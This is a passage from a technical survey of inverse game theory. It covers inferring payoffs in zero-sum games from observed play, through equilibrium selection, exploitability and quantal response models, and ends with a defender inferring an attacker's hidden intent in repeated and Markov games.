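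The regulariser might have determined much of the learned reward, so Wang and Klabjan looked at the policies after 20,000 of the 500,000 iterations, when the reward still came mostly from the regulariser. The prey went to two opposite corners and the predators stayed on the diagonal between them, which makes sense if only the average distance matters. By the end, the predators were chasing the prey in a coordinated way, so the demonstrations must have changed the reward. But Wang and Klabjan compared behaviour, not correlations, so we don't know how much of the final correlation the regulariser would have produced alone.

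The learned rewards also covered a narrower range when the experts made more mistakes. This is to be expected, because scaling down the reward lowers the loss, and lowers it by more when the experts make more mistakes.

The simulated mistakes were random, unlike a pitcher's steady preference for fastballs. Wang and Klabjan also used the same training algorithm to create the experts and to find equilibria for the candidate rewards, so it may have tended towards similar equilibria both times. The experiment is therefore a weak test of their claim that the choice among equilibria does no harm.

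### What the choice of equilibrium does to the loss

Wang and Klabjan rely on the game's unique value, but it cancels out of their loss because it enters one gap with a minus sign and the other with a plus sign. Only the experts' scores against the selected f\* and g\* remain.

If the experts play perfectly, the choice of equilibrium does no harm at the true reward. Equilibria in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so (f\*, gᴱ) and (fᴱ, g\*) are also equilibria. Both pairs earn the game's value, so the loss is zero for every choice of f\* and g\*. Since the loss can't be negative, no other reward can have a lower loss than the true one.

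With imperfect experts, the choice can change which reward looks best. Consider two candidate payoff matrices for player 1.

| Candidate A | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 3 | 1 |

| Candidate B | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both games have a value of 0, and player 2's only minimax strategy is to choose column 1 every time. All of player 1's strategies are minimax, because no payoff is negative. Suppose the observed player 2 chooses column 3 one time in ten and column 1 otherwise. The observed player 1 earns 0 against column 1 with either row, so the whole loss comes from player 2's mistakes.

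| Equilibrium strategy selected for player 1 | Loss for A | Loss for B | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always top | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| Always bottom | 0.1 | 0.2 | A |
| Half and half | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |

The problem remains even though all the equilibria have the same value, because the ranking changes with the selected strategy for the same data and candidates.

The problem also affects games with only one equilibrium. Adding 0.001 to the top-left payoff of candidate A makes always choosing the top row player 1's only minimax strategy, with a loss of about 0.3. Adding 0.001 to the bottom-left payoff instead makes always choosing the bottom row the only minimax strategy, with a loss of about 0.1. So when an algorithm adjusts rewards in small steps, the loss can jump even though the reward has hardly changed.

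The same can happen in the chasing game. Suppose the candidate reward for the prey is their average distance from the predators, with one predator and one prey in the bottom-left corner and the other two in the top-right. The distances from any square to two opposite corners add up to 8, so the prey can keep the average at 4 by staying in their corners. The predators can hold it to 4 or less by staying in theirs, so staying is optimal for them. It is also optimal for the predators to each move one square inwards along the bottom and top edges, because their positions remain mirror images of each other through the centre of the grid.

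Suppose the prey in the bottom-left corner now mistakenly steps one square to the right. If the predators stay, the average remains 4 and the prey loses nothing. If they move inwards, the average falls to 3.5 for one round, and the prey loses 0.45 after discounting.

An analyst could remove the arbitrariness by always using the equilibrium that gives the largest loss, or always the one that gives the smallest. In a matrix game, a linear program can find either, because player 1's minimax strategies form a polytope and the experts' scores are linear in them. But the two rules can give different results. The first favours B, whose largest loss is 0.2 compared with 0.3 for A, while the second favours A, whose smallest loss is 0.1 compared with 0.2 for B.

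Neither rule fixes another weakness of the loss. In ordinary matching pennies, each player's only equilibrium strategy is the fair coin, which earns exactly 0 against any opponent. The loss is therefore zero whatever the experts do, even if one always plays heads. Matching pennies thus fits all data from two players with two actions each as well as the zero reward does, and requiring the payoffs to vary would not exclude it. More generally, the loss counts only moves that lower an expert's payoff against the selected equilibrium opponent. It does not change when an expert mixes the remaining moves in the wrong proportions. The scores in the chasing game have the same limitation, because the learned policies faced only equilibrium opponents. A different opponent might still exploit a policy that does well against those.

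### Exploitability

An analyst can avoid choosing an equilibrium by pitting each expert against the best possible opponent instead. For observed strategies x and y in a matrix game, this gives

E(A) = max_i (Ay)ᵢ − min_j (xᵀA)ⱼ.

The first term is player 1's best possible result against y, and the second is player 2's best possible result against x. Their difference is the combined exploitability of the two strategies, the same Nash gap used to measure the quality of cloned policies. The game's value cancels here too, but no equilibrium strategy replaces it, so there is no need to choose among equilibria.

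The combined exploitability is 0.3 for candidate A and 0.2 for candidate B, so B always fits better. In matching pennies, a player 1 who always chooses heads against a fair coin has an exploitability of 1, although the value-gap loss is zero. Exploitability is never smaller than the value-gap loss, because the best opponent does at least as well as one who plays an equilibrium strategy. Small changes in the payoffs change exploitability only slightly, so the sudden jumps disappear.

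In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) build a method on this idea for games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. They add up what each player could gain by deviating alone, and search for payoff parameters that minimize this total. One part of their algorithm adjusts the payoffs to reduce the total, while another adjusts the deviations to increase it. They prove that if some parameters make the observed play an equilibrium, the solutions to the search are exactly those parameters.

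This search is often easier than finding an equilibrium. In a zero-sum matrix game, it becomes a linear program that relaxes the exact minimax conditions. The program keeps the row payoffs below one number and the column payoffs above another, and minimizes the difference between the two. Goktas and colleagues also give a guarantee for Markov games, but the number of iterations grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, so an error ten times smaller requires ten billion times as many iterations.

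Their theorems assume that the observed play is an equilibrium, but exploitability is still meaningful when it isn't. The analyst can keep every payoff matrix under which the observed play's exploitability is below a tolerance, much as Barbara and colleagues do with their α. They observe that most other methods add a selection rule or further assumptions to choose a single answer. The analyst still has to fix the scale of the payoffs, because exploitability shrinks with them, as the value-gap loss does.

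When only samples of play are available, Goktas and colleagues search for payoffs and equilibrium policies together. Their objective adds the mismatch between simulated and recorded observations to the exploitability of the simulated policies, so in effect they choose the equilibrium that best fits the data. If the experts are imperfect, though, there may be no plausible reward with an equilibrium that matches their recorded play, and the estimate then depends on how the analyst weights mismatch against exploitability.

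Choosing the reward with the lowest exploitability can also lead the analyst to misread a mistake as a preference. Suppose the true game is matching pennies with stakes of 1, player 2 tosses a fair coin, and player 1 plays heads 60 per cent of the time out of habit. The exploitability is then 0.2. If the stakes were 1.5 whenever player 1 chose tails, the same behaviour would be an exact equilibrium with an exploitability of 0, so the analyst would infer the wrong stakes. The value-gap loss is zero for both games, so it doesn't favour the wrong one, but the analyst can't use it to identify the right one either. To distinguish a player with a bad habit from one who has more at stake on tails, the analyst needs to know something about how players make mistakes.

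## Noisy players and the single equilibrium of entropy-regularised zero-sum games

One simple assumption is that players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey built this assumption into the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds imperfectly to an opponent who does the same. A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium for any given amount of noise, so an analyst who adopts this concept seems not to need to ask which equilibrium the players selected.

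### Mistakes that depend on their cost

In the standard version, called logit, the players' probabilities satisfy

xᵢ = exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp((Ay)ₖ/τ) for each row i,

yⱼ = exp(−(xᵀA)ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−(xᵀA)ₖ/τ) for each column j.

Here (Ay)ᵢ is player 1's average payoff from row i, and (xᵀA)ⱼ is player 2's average loss from column j. The noise level τ is positive and has the same units as the payoffs. An action that earns τ less than another is about 37 per cent as likely, and one that earns 10τ less is played about once for every 22,000 times the better action is played. Every action has a positive probability, and when τ is very large, players choose almost uniformly at random.

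The same formulas describe a player who likes being unpredictable. The entropy of a strategy, H(x) = −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ, is zero for a pure strategy and highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose player 1 maximises the expected payoff plus a bonus of τH(x). At the best x, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so (Ay)ᵢ − τ log xᵢ must be the same for every row. That is the first logit equation, and the second follows in the same way for player 2. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of

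F(x, y) = xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y).

Player 1 can't affect H(y) and player 2 can't affect H(x), so combining both bonuses in one function changes neither player's best response. The resulting entropy-regularised game is still zero-sum, because player 1 maximises F and player 2 minimises it.

### Why the zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium

F is concave in x and convex in y, and von Neumann's theorem extends to such functions, so F has at least one saddle point. Suppose it had two, (x, y) and (x′, y′). The proof of interchangeability uses only the saddle-point conditions, so it applies to F as well, and (x′, y) is also a saddle point. Both x and x′ then maximise F against y. But entropy is strictly concave, so the strategy halfway between two different strategies has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If x and x′ differed, the strategy halfway between them would therefore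 score higher against y than either, so x = x′. The same argument shows that y = y′.

In a general-sum game, the two players' payoffs no longer form a single function, and the proof fails. Take the coordination game in which a match on A pays both players 3 and a match on B pays both 1. A player whose partner chooses A with probability p earns 4p − 1 more from A than from B. The more often one player chooses A, the more often the other does too, so in equilibrium both use the same p, and

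p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 1)/τ)).

At τ = 1/4 this equation has three solutions, in which the players choose A about 3 per cent, 13 per cent and almost 100 per cent of the time. The lower two disappear at a τ of about 0.28. In the one that remains at τ = 1/2, the players choose A 99.7 per cent of the time. Any finite game has a single logit equilibrium if τ is large enough, because very noisy players hardly react to each other. The map from a pair of strategies to the players' responses is then a contraction, like the one in Shapley's proof, and so has one fixed point.

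Zero-sum games need no such minimum. At any τ, the payoff matrix determines the probability of every action, which provides the likelihood that the Bayesian method lacked for games with several minimax pairs. Sessions of the same game at the same noise level also share an equilibrium, so an analyst can pool their data without losing information about the payoffs.

### Learning payoffs by differentiating through the equilibrium

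Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, preferred this equilibrium to Nash's partly because it is unique and partly because its strategies change smoothly with the payoffs. In the three-column game, a fee of 0.01 for sitting out leaves player 2 with only one minimax strategy, but at τ = 0.1 it lowers the quantal response probability of sitting out only from 33.3 to 31.1 per cent.

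Smoothness makes it possible to learn payoffs the way one trains a neural network. Starting from a guess at the payoff matrix, the program solves for the equilibrium and computes how probable the observed actions are. It then calculates how that probability would change if each payoff changed slightly, and adjusts the payoffs to make the observed actions more likely. To calculate the change in probability, Ling and colleagues differentiate the equations that define the equilibrium, which gives a linear system for the change in x and y that results from a small change in A.

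The payoffs can depend on circumstances the analyst observes, such as the weather in a game between rangers and poachers. The method also covers games in which players move in turn with hidden information. One-card poker would be unmanageable as a matrix because each player has about 67 million (2²⁶) pure strategies. Ling and colleagues instead assign probabilities to the moves at each decision point, adapt the entropy bonus accordingly, and prove that the equilibrium is the same as in the matrix version. They report recovering the unknown quantities in a version of rock-paper-scissors, in one-card poker and in a security game.

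They add that observed play does not determine the payoffs in general. In their rock-paper-scissors example, each of the three ways of winning has its own stake. Let r, p and s be the equilibrium probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, which are the same for both players because the game is symmetric. Suppose the stake rises by ts for paper beating rock, by tp for rock beating scissors and by tr for scissors beating paper, where t is any number. A rock player then loses an extra ts against paper and wins an extra tp against scissors, for an average change of −p × ts + s × tp = 0. The changes also cancel for paper and scissors players, so nobody's behaviour changes, and play at one fixed set of stakes can't reveal all three. Ling and colleagues let the stakes vary with an observed context, and each new context supplies further equations.

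### Logarithms turn the problem into linear equations

An analyst who knows both strategies does not have to solve for an equilibrium at all. Dividing the logit formula for row i by the one for row 1 cancels the sums, and taking logarithms leaves

(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁ = τ log(xᵢ/x₁) for i = 2, …, m,

(xᵀA)ⱼ − (xᵀA)₁ = −τ log(yⱼ/y₁) for j = 2, …, n.

With x, y and τ known, these are m + n − 2 linear equations in the mn payoffs.

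Noisy players give no more equations than exact minimax players who use all their actions. But the right-hand sides are all zero for exact players, and usually not for noisy ones. The zero matrix therefore fits noisy players only if both choose uniformly at random. If the analyst knows τ, doubling every payoff in a matrix that fits also usually gives one that doesn't.

These equations would also hold in a general-sum game at whichever logit equilibrium the players had reached, using each player's own matrix. Uniqueness matters when the analyst pools sessions or, like Ling and colleagues, predicts play from a candidate matrix.

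To get a single answer, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the two actions. The unknowns are then the vector θ of d weights, and the equations take the form Xθ = c. The matrix X depends on the features and the observed strategies, and c contains the logarithms. There is exactly one solution when X has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2. It also requires that no combination of the features is constant across all cells of the payoff matrix, because adding a constant to every payoff does not change the payoff differences between actions.

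### An example with two unknown payoffs

Suppose player 1 receives a if both players choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. The noise level is 1. Player 1 chooses the first row with probability 0.4, and player 2 chooses the first column with probability 0.3. Comparing the first action with the second for each player gives

0.3a − 0.7b = log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.405,

0.4a − 0.6b = −log(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.847.

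The solution is a ≈ 8.4 and b ≈ 4.2.

An analyst who assumed perfect play could explain these frequencies only with a = b = 0, because player 1's indifference would require a = 7b/3 and player 2's would require a = 3b/2.

For general probabilities p and q, the determinant of the two equations is p − q, so the rank condition fails when p = q. The equations then have the same left-hand side but opposite right-hand sides, so they are consistent only if p = q = 1/2. In that case they imply only that a = b, and we cannot infer the size of the stakes from the players' choices.

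The estimates are unreliable even when p and q are merely close. In 100 rounds, the first column could easily appear 35 times instead of 30. With q = 0.35, the equations give a ≈ 12.9 and b ≈ 7.6.

An analyst who uses these equations also attributes every departure from uniform choice to payoffs. The player described earlier chooses heads 60 per cent of the time out of habit, against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Using the logit model, the analyst infers that heads earns this player about 0.41τ more than tails, although the two earn the same. The analyst can use the model to separate mistakes from preferences only if the mistakes follow the logit pattern.

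### Estimation from a sample

Liao and colleagues estimate θ in two steps. They count how often each player chose each action, and then insert these frequencies into X and c and find the θ that comes closest to solving the equations, by least squares. If the rank condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error of the estimated payoff matrix, summed over all its entries, is at most on the order of

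(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N

after N observed rounds. To halve the error, the analyst therefore needs about four times as much data.

The constant in this rate can be very large, because the equations contain logarithms of frequencies and the logarithm of a small frequency is hard to estimate. If an action never appears in the sample, its estimated logarithm is minus infinity. The bound applies only once the errors in the frequencies are smaller than the smallest true probability. A better player makes serious mistakes less often, so it takes more data to learn how much payoff they lose.

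When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues return the set of every θ of limited length whose squared error in the equations is below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With high probability, this set includes all the weights that fit the true equilibrium, and its Hausdorff distance from the set of those weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For exact minimax play, this distance could jump when an action went from unused to rarely used, but noisy players use every action, so all the equations always apply.

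An earlier conference version by Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also proposes choosing the shortest θ in the set, which they argue avoids needlessly large coefficients. In the two-payoff example, however, the data don't determine the stakes when p = q = 1/2, and the shortest solution is then a = b = 0, which is the zero reward again.

Their simulations cover both situations. In the first, one player has four actions and the other has six, there are two unknown weights, and the noise level is 2. As the number of rounds N increased from 1,000 to 1,000,000, with 100 repetitions at each size, the errors in the weights and payoffs fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In the second, both players have six actions and the data do not determine all six weights. The estimated payoffs did not reliably approach the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them did approach the true equilibrium. That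 is enough to predict further play of the same game, but it would not be enough if the rules changed, as in the simulated auction when the valuations of the bidder's opponents fell.

### Markov games

In a Markov game, the logit equations hold in each state, with the matrix of continuation values in place of the payoff matrix. Liao and colleagues study games with a fixed number of steps and work backwards from the last step. At each step they solve the linear equations for the continuation values, estimate from the data where each pair of actions leads, and subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. Since every reward depends on later values, a reward is fully determined only if the rank condition holds at its own step and at all later ones.

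Under their assumptions, though, the rank condition can't hold. They assume that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the same features that make up the rewards. These probabilities add up to 1, so adding up the weights for all next states gives a set of weights under which the features combine to 1 for every state and choice of actions. An analyst can add any multiple of these weights to θ, which shifts all the continuation values at a step by the same amount and changes nobody's behaviour. At best, then, the rewards at each step can be identified only up to a constant. This constant doesn't affect predictions of play, but it does affect the accuracy of the estimated rewards.

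It may help to explain the results of their Markov experiment, which has four states, six steps and five actions per player.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times the data, the error in predicted play falls by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected from a 1/√N rate. The error in the rewards falls by a factor of only 1.7, and the last doubling of the sample reduces it by 8 per cent. Liao and colleagues take these results to confirm that their method is consistent. Their theorem supports this for the set of rewards that fit, whose estimation error shrinks at the expected rate. But the table gives little reason to think that a single estimate from the set approaches the true reward.

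The theorem also needs every state to have a minimum probability of appearing at every step. Noise helps meet this condition. In the two-state version of the three-column game, a logit player 2 sometimes enters the coin-tossing state, which an exact player 2 might never do. Estimating policies in rarely visited states still takes a lot of data, so Liao and colleagues give a second method. It uses maximum likelihood to estimate each player's policy across all states at once, assuming that a limited number of features determines the policy. Its guarantee applies to the average error, weighted by how often play visits each state.

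### Payoffs and noise on the same scale

All of these estimates assume that the analyst knows τ, and Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out how much they depend on this assumption. The logit equations contain only the ratio of the payoffs to τ, so doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. Careful players with little at stake can therefore behave exactly like careless players with a lot at stake. In the two-payoff example, the same choices would give a ≈ 16.7 and b ≈ 8.3 if τ were 2.

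Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the analyst knows the length of θ, which they usually set to 1. They solve the least-squares problem as if τ were 1, which gives an estimate of θ/τ. The length of this estimate should be 1/τ, so its reciprocal gives τ, and rescaling the estimate to length 1 gives θ. In the example, (8.4, 4.2) has a length of about 9.3, so τ ≈ 0.107, a ≈ 0.90 and b ≈ 0.45. They prove that this identifies both θ and τ exactly when the rank condition holds and at least one player's choices are not uniform. The errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

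They compared their method with that of Liao and colleagues in simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true noise level of 2, using 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Noise level assumed | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | none | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors come almost entirely from the scale of θ. Assuming half the true noise halves the estimated θ, which puts it 0.5 away from a true vector of length 1, and assuming twice the noise puts it 1 away. The new method does as well as the old one with the correct τ, but only because it is given the correct length of θ instead. When Virk and colleagues gave their method a length that was wrong by a factor of up to ten in either direction, the estimated τ was wrong by the same factor, but the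 relative sizes of the weights remained accurate. For many purposes the analyst needs only these relative sizes. If the analyst wants the actual stakes, a single payoff known in money would set the scale as well as the length of θ does.

The simulated players were also very noisy. The payoffs had a standard deviation of 1, and averaging over an opponent's ten roughly equally likely actions reduces the differences in expected payoff between a player's own actions to about 0.3. At τ = 2, most actions then have a probability within about 20 per cent of 1/10, and each appears about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds. The experiment does not show how well the method works for skilled players, whose rare mistakes are the hardest to measure.

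Both methods give the two players the same noise level. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019) instead learns a separate noise level for each player from the data, and lets these levels differ between stages of a game. The paper gives the example of a strong and a weak player at rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. The two use different strategies, and if their noise levels are assumed equal, no change of stakes that keeps the game symmetric can reproduce the difference. The equilibrium is still unique because each player's entropy bonus remains strictly concave.

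However, separate noise levels add unknowns. If the analyst in the two-payoff example knows neither player's noise level, even the ratio of a to b could be anywhere between 3/2 and 7/3, the values it would have if one player or the other played perfectly. Fixing the length of (a, b) would not narrow this range.

### Which equilibrium remains as the noise vanishes

An analyst who believes the players are nearly perfect might use the logit model with a tiny τ only to get a unique equilibrium. As τ approaches zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium in which each player uses the minimax strategy with the highest entropy.

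To see why, let (x, y) be the equilibrium at noise level τ, and let x\* and y\* be any minimax strategies. Neither player can improve F by switching to these, so F(x\*, y) ≤ F(x, y) ≤ F(x, y\*). Written out, the outer terms give

u(x\*, y) + τH(x\*) − τH(y) ≤ u(x, y\*) + τH(x) − τH(y\*).

Since x\* guarantees player 1 at least the value v, and y\* holds player 1 to at most v, u(x\*, y) is at least as large as u(x, y\*). The inequality can therefore hold only if

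H(x\*) + H(y\*) ≤ H(x) + H(y).

At every noise level, then, the players' combined entropy is at least that of any minimax pair. In the limit as the noise vanishes, their strategies are minimax, so they must have the highest combined entropy of all minimax pairs. Any minimax strategy for one player can be paired with any minimax strategy for the other, so each player's limiting strategy must have the highest entropy among that player's minimax strategies. That strategy is unique because each player's minimax strategies form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave.

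Regularisation is therefore a selection rule that makes the equilibrium unique by assuming that players who are indifferent between minimax strategies choose the most random one. In the three-column game, player 2 then plays heads, plays tails and sits out a third of the time each (q = 1/3). This is the equilibrium at every noise level, since player 1's fair coin makes all three columns equally good. The rule has some appeal for an indifferent player with no other motive, but people also have habits and customs, which exact minimax reasoning does not rule out.

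If player 2 chooses by a rule other than the logit rule, the analyst mistakes the effect of that rule for a preference. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 chooses heads and tails equally often. The logit equations then imply that sitting out has the following advantages for player 2.

| How often player 2 sits out | Inferred advantage of sitting out |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3.9τ |
| 33.3% | 0 |
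| 50% | 0.7τ |
| 99% | 5.3τ |

All four strategies are minimax in the true game, where sitting out has no advantage. If τ = 1, the last row implies that sitting out is worth more than five times the stake on the coins. With τ = 0.01, the inferred advantage shrinks to 0.053, but it is infinite at any noise level for a player who always sits out.

Choosing the shortest solution makes the problem worse. Suppose the unknowns are the stake on the coins and the payoff for sitting out. When both players treat heads and tails alike, the equations don't constrain the stake, so the shortest solution sets it to zero. An analyst who saw a player sit out 99 per cent of the time would infer that the coins don't matter and player 2 cares only about sitting out, when in the true game only the coins have any payoff.

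The selection rule can also make weak evidence look almost conclusive. In the earlier example, 20 rounds of sitting out favoured the variant in which player 1 pays 0.01 each time, but only by 21 to 1 if every q was equally likely. With a noise level far below 0.01, the logit model gives those 20 choices a probability of nearly 1 in the variant and (1/3)²⁰ in the three-column game, so the same data favour the variant by about 3.5 billion to 1.

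The most random strategy even depends on how the analyst lists the actions. Suppose player 2 can sit out by leaving the coin on the table or by keeping it in a pocket. If the analyst counts these as two actions, the model predicts each of the four actions a quarter of the time, so player 2 should sit out in half of all rounds instead of a third, even though the game is the same. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a different colour should not change how many people take the bus. Ling and colleagues address it in their 2019 paper by grouping similar actions, so that a player first chooses a group and then an action within it. But the analyst has to supply the groups, and different groupings lead the analyst to infer different payoffs from the same record of play.

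## Inferring the payoff while playing against an opponent who knows it

The methods so far estimate payoffs from outside the game. Here one of the players has to estimate them during the game, and loses whatever the opponent wins. The opponent therefore has a reason to hide its preferences, unlike someone choosing between a red bus and a blue one while an analyst counts passengers. For example, an intruder in a computer network has a reason to hide because the defender will use anything the intrusion reveals to block it.

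*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with network security in mind. One attacker may want payment details, while another wants the computer that controls a factory's machinery, and either may at first act as if it wanted the other target. The paper cites Operation Fortitude, from the Second World War, as a real example of such deception. In the cooperative version, an expert wants the learner to understand the goal, and the two players' task reduces to that of a single decision-maker. This reduction is impossible when the players' interests are opposed.

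### The defender's belief as part of the state

An attacker and a defender play a zero-sum Markov game whose reward depends on an intent θ, drawn at the start from a finite list. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the attacker sees the result. In each round the attacker chooses an action a and the defender an action d. Both then see the two actions and the next state s′, but not the rewards.

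Suppose the defender knows the attacker's strategy π, which gives the probability π(a | s, θ) of each action for each intent. A defender whose belief is b, a list of probabilities for the intents, can then update it by Bayes' rule after seeing a:

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′),

where the sum runs over all intents θ′. An action that is equally likely under every intent leaves the belief unchanged.

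The value of the game satisfies a formula much like Shapley's, with the belief added to the state:

v(s, b) = max_π min_ρ E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ v(s′, b′) ],

where ρ is the defender's strategy for the round. The attacker's strategy affects both terms, since it earns the immediate reward and also determines what the defender will believe next. The step is again a contraction, so the value is unique. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Zhang and colleagues solve a linear program at each of a finite set of beliefs and interpolate between them.

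### What the attacker gives away by using its information

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler first analysed this trade-off in the 1960s, in games that repeat one payoff matrix forever. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (Pahl, 2021) gives two small examples in their style. In the first, the attacker wins 1 in one cell of the matrix and 0 in the others. That cell is top-left under payoffs 1 and bottom-right under payoffs 2, and the two cases are equally likely.

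An attacker who ignores its information and plays the top row half the time wins 1/4 per round on average, whatever the defender does. If it instead always plays the winning row, it earns 1/2 in the first round, but the defender then knows the payoffs and avoids the winning column, so the attacker earns nothing more.

The attacker can also reveal only part of what it knows, by playing the winning row with probability p in the first round and revealing nothing more after that. It earns p/2 in the first round. The defender's belief in the true payoffs then rises to p if the attacker played the winning row and falls to 1 − p otherwise. In both cases the attacker can guarantee p(1 − p) in each later round, which is the value of the game when neither player knows more than that belief.

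| Probability of the winning row | First round | Each later round | Total, γ = 0.3 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.46 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An attacker should use its information at once if it is impatient and mostly hide it if it is patient. Even at γ = 0.9, playing the winning row with probability 0.53 yields about 2.507, slightly more than hiding the information completely.

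Pahl's second example has three columns. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff under payoffs 1, then under payoffs 2.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 or −2 |
| Bottom | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | −2 or 2 |

If the attacker reveals the payoffs, the defender plays middle under payoffs 1 and left under payoffs 2, and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker hides them, the defender plays right, where both rows average 0. But the attacker can get 1 per round by revealing a little. It opens with top with probability 1/4 under payoffs 1 and 3/4 under payoffs 2. After seeing top, the defender gives payoffs 1 a probability of 1/4. The attacker then plays bottom forever, which averages 1 against left, 3 against middle and 1 against right. If the attacker opens with bottom instead, the defender gives payoffs 1 a probability of 3/4, and playing top forever guarantees the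 attacker 1 in the same way.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both examples. Let u(q) be the value of the game in which the attacker hides its information and payoffs 1 have probability q. When the players care only about their long-run average payoff, the value of the repeated game is the smallest concave function nowhere below u. In the first example, u(q) = q(1 − q), which is already concave, so hiding is optimal. In the second, u is 0 at q = 1/2 but 1 at 1/4 and 3/4, so the attacker gains by splitting the belief between those two points.

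### The same moves can support different beliefs

Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing the attacker's strategy, and the attacker may have several optimal ones. Suppose the players repeat matching pennies with a stake of either 1 or 2, equally likely, and only player 1 knows which. The value is 0, since either player can guarantee it by tossing a fair coin every round. Player 1 can also guarantee 0 by favouring heads in the first round when the stake is 1 and favouring tails half as strongly when it is 2, because the two biases cancel in expected payoff. If player 1 tosses fair coins from the second round on, the following three strategies are all optimal for any γ.

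| First-round heads, stake 1 | First-round heads, stake 2 | Belief in stake 1 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| 90% | 30% | 3/4 |
| 10% | 70% | 1/8 |

After seeing heads, followed by any number of fair tosses, player 2 can justify a belief of 1/2, 3/4 or 1/8. More rounds don't help, because the later tosses are equally likely under both stakes. The value of the game is the same for all three strategies, so player 2 can't use it to work out which belief is right.

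The attacker in the three-column example has a similar choice. Pahl proves that some games where the standard optimal strategy sends signals also have optimal strategies that send none as long as both players stay on the equilibrium path. Here the players could repeat a cycle of four rounds: top-left, top-middle, top-right, bottom-right. The attacker earns 4, 0, 2 and −2 under payoffs 1, and 0, 4, −2 and 2 under payoffs 2, so the average is 1 either way. If the defender leaves the cycle, the attacker switches to the signalling strategy, which also guarantees a long-run average of 1. A defender who stays in the cycle loses no more than against the signalling attacker, but learns nothing about the payoffs.

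A defender who relies on a wrong assumption about how the attacker plays can lose heavily. In the first example, suppose the defender expects the attacker to play the winning row in round one and to choose at random afterwards. An attacker with payoffs 2 can open with top. The defender then becomes certain of payoffs 1 and plays right in every later round, while the attacker plays bottom and wins 1 each time. No later move changes the defender's mind, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of zero at zero.

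### How the defender can do without a belief

Zhang and colleagues recognise that the defender can't solve the first formula, because it can't compute b′ without knowing the attacker's strategy. Their second formula doesn't use the belief.

The idea is easiest to see in the repeated games, where the defender limits what the attacker can earn under each possible payoff instead of asking which payoffs are likely. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* describes this approach for Aumann and Maschler's games, and *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) credits Elon Kohlberg with an explicit optimal strategy for the less informed player.

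In the first example, the defender tracks what the attacker would have earned per round so far, on average, under payoffs 1 and under payoffs 2. As *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) explains, holding each average below its own cap is enough, and here both caps are 1/4. Suppose the averages are 0.35 and 0.28, which exceed the caps by 0.10 and 0.03. The defender then plays as if payoffs 1 and 2 had probabilities 10/13 and 3/13, in proportion to these excesses, and so chooses left with probability 3/13. The defender can compute these probabilities without knowing anything about the attacker's strategy. If the attacker keeps playing top under payoffs 1, the defender soon plays right.

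Zhang and colleagues do the same for discounted Markov games by means of an auxiliary "dual" game. In it, the attacker chooses the intent θ instead of receiving it by chance, and collects a bonus ζ(θ) that depends on the choice. Slightly simplified, the value w of this game satisfies

w(s, ζ) = min_{ρ, ξ} max_{a, θ} { ζ(θ) + E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ ( w(s′, ξ_{a,s′}) − ξ_{a,s′}(θ) ) ] }.

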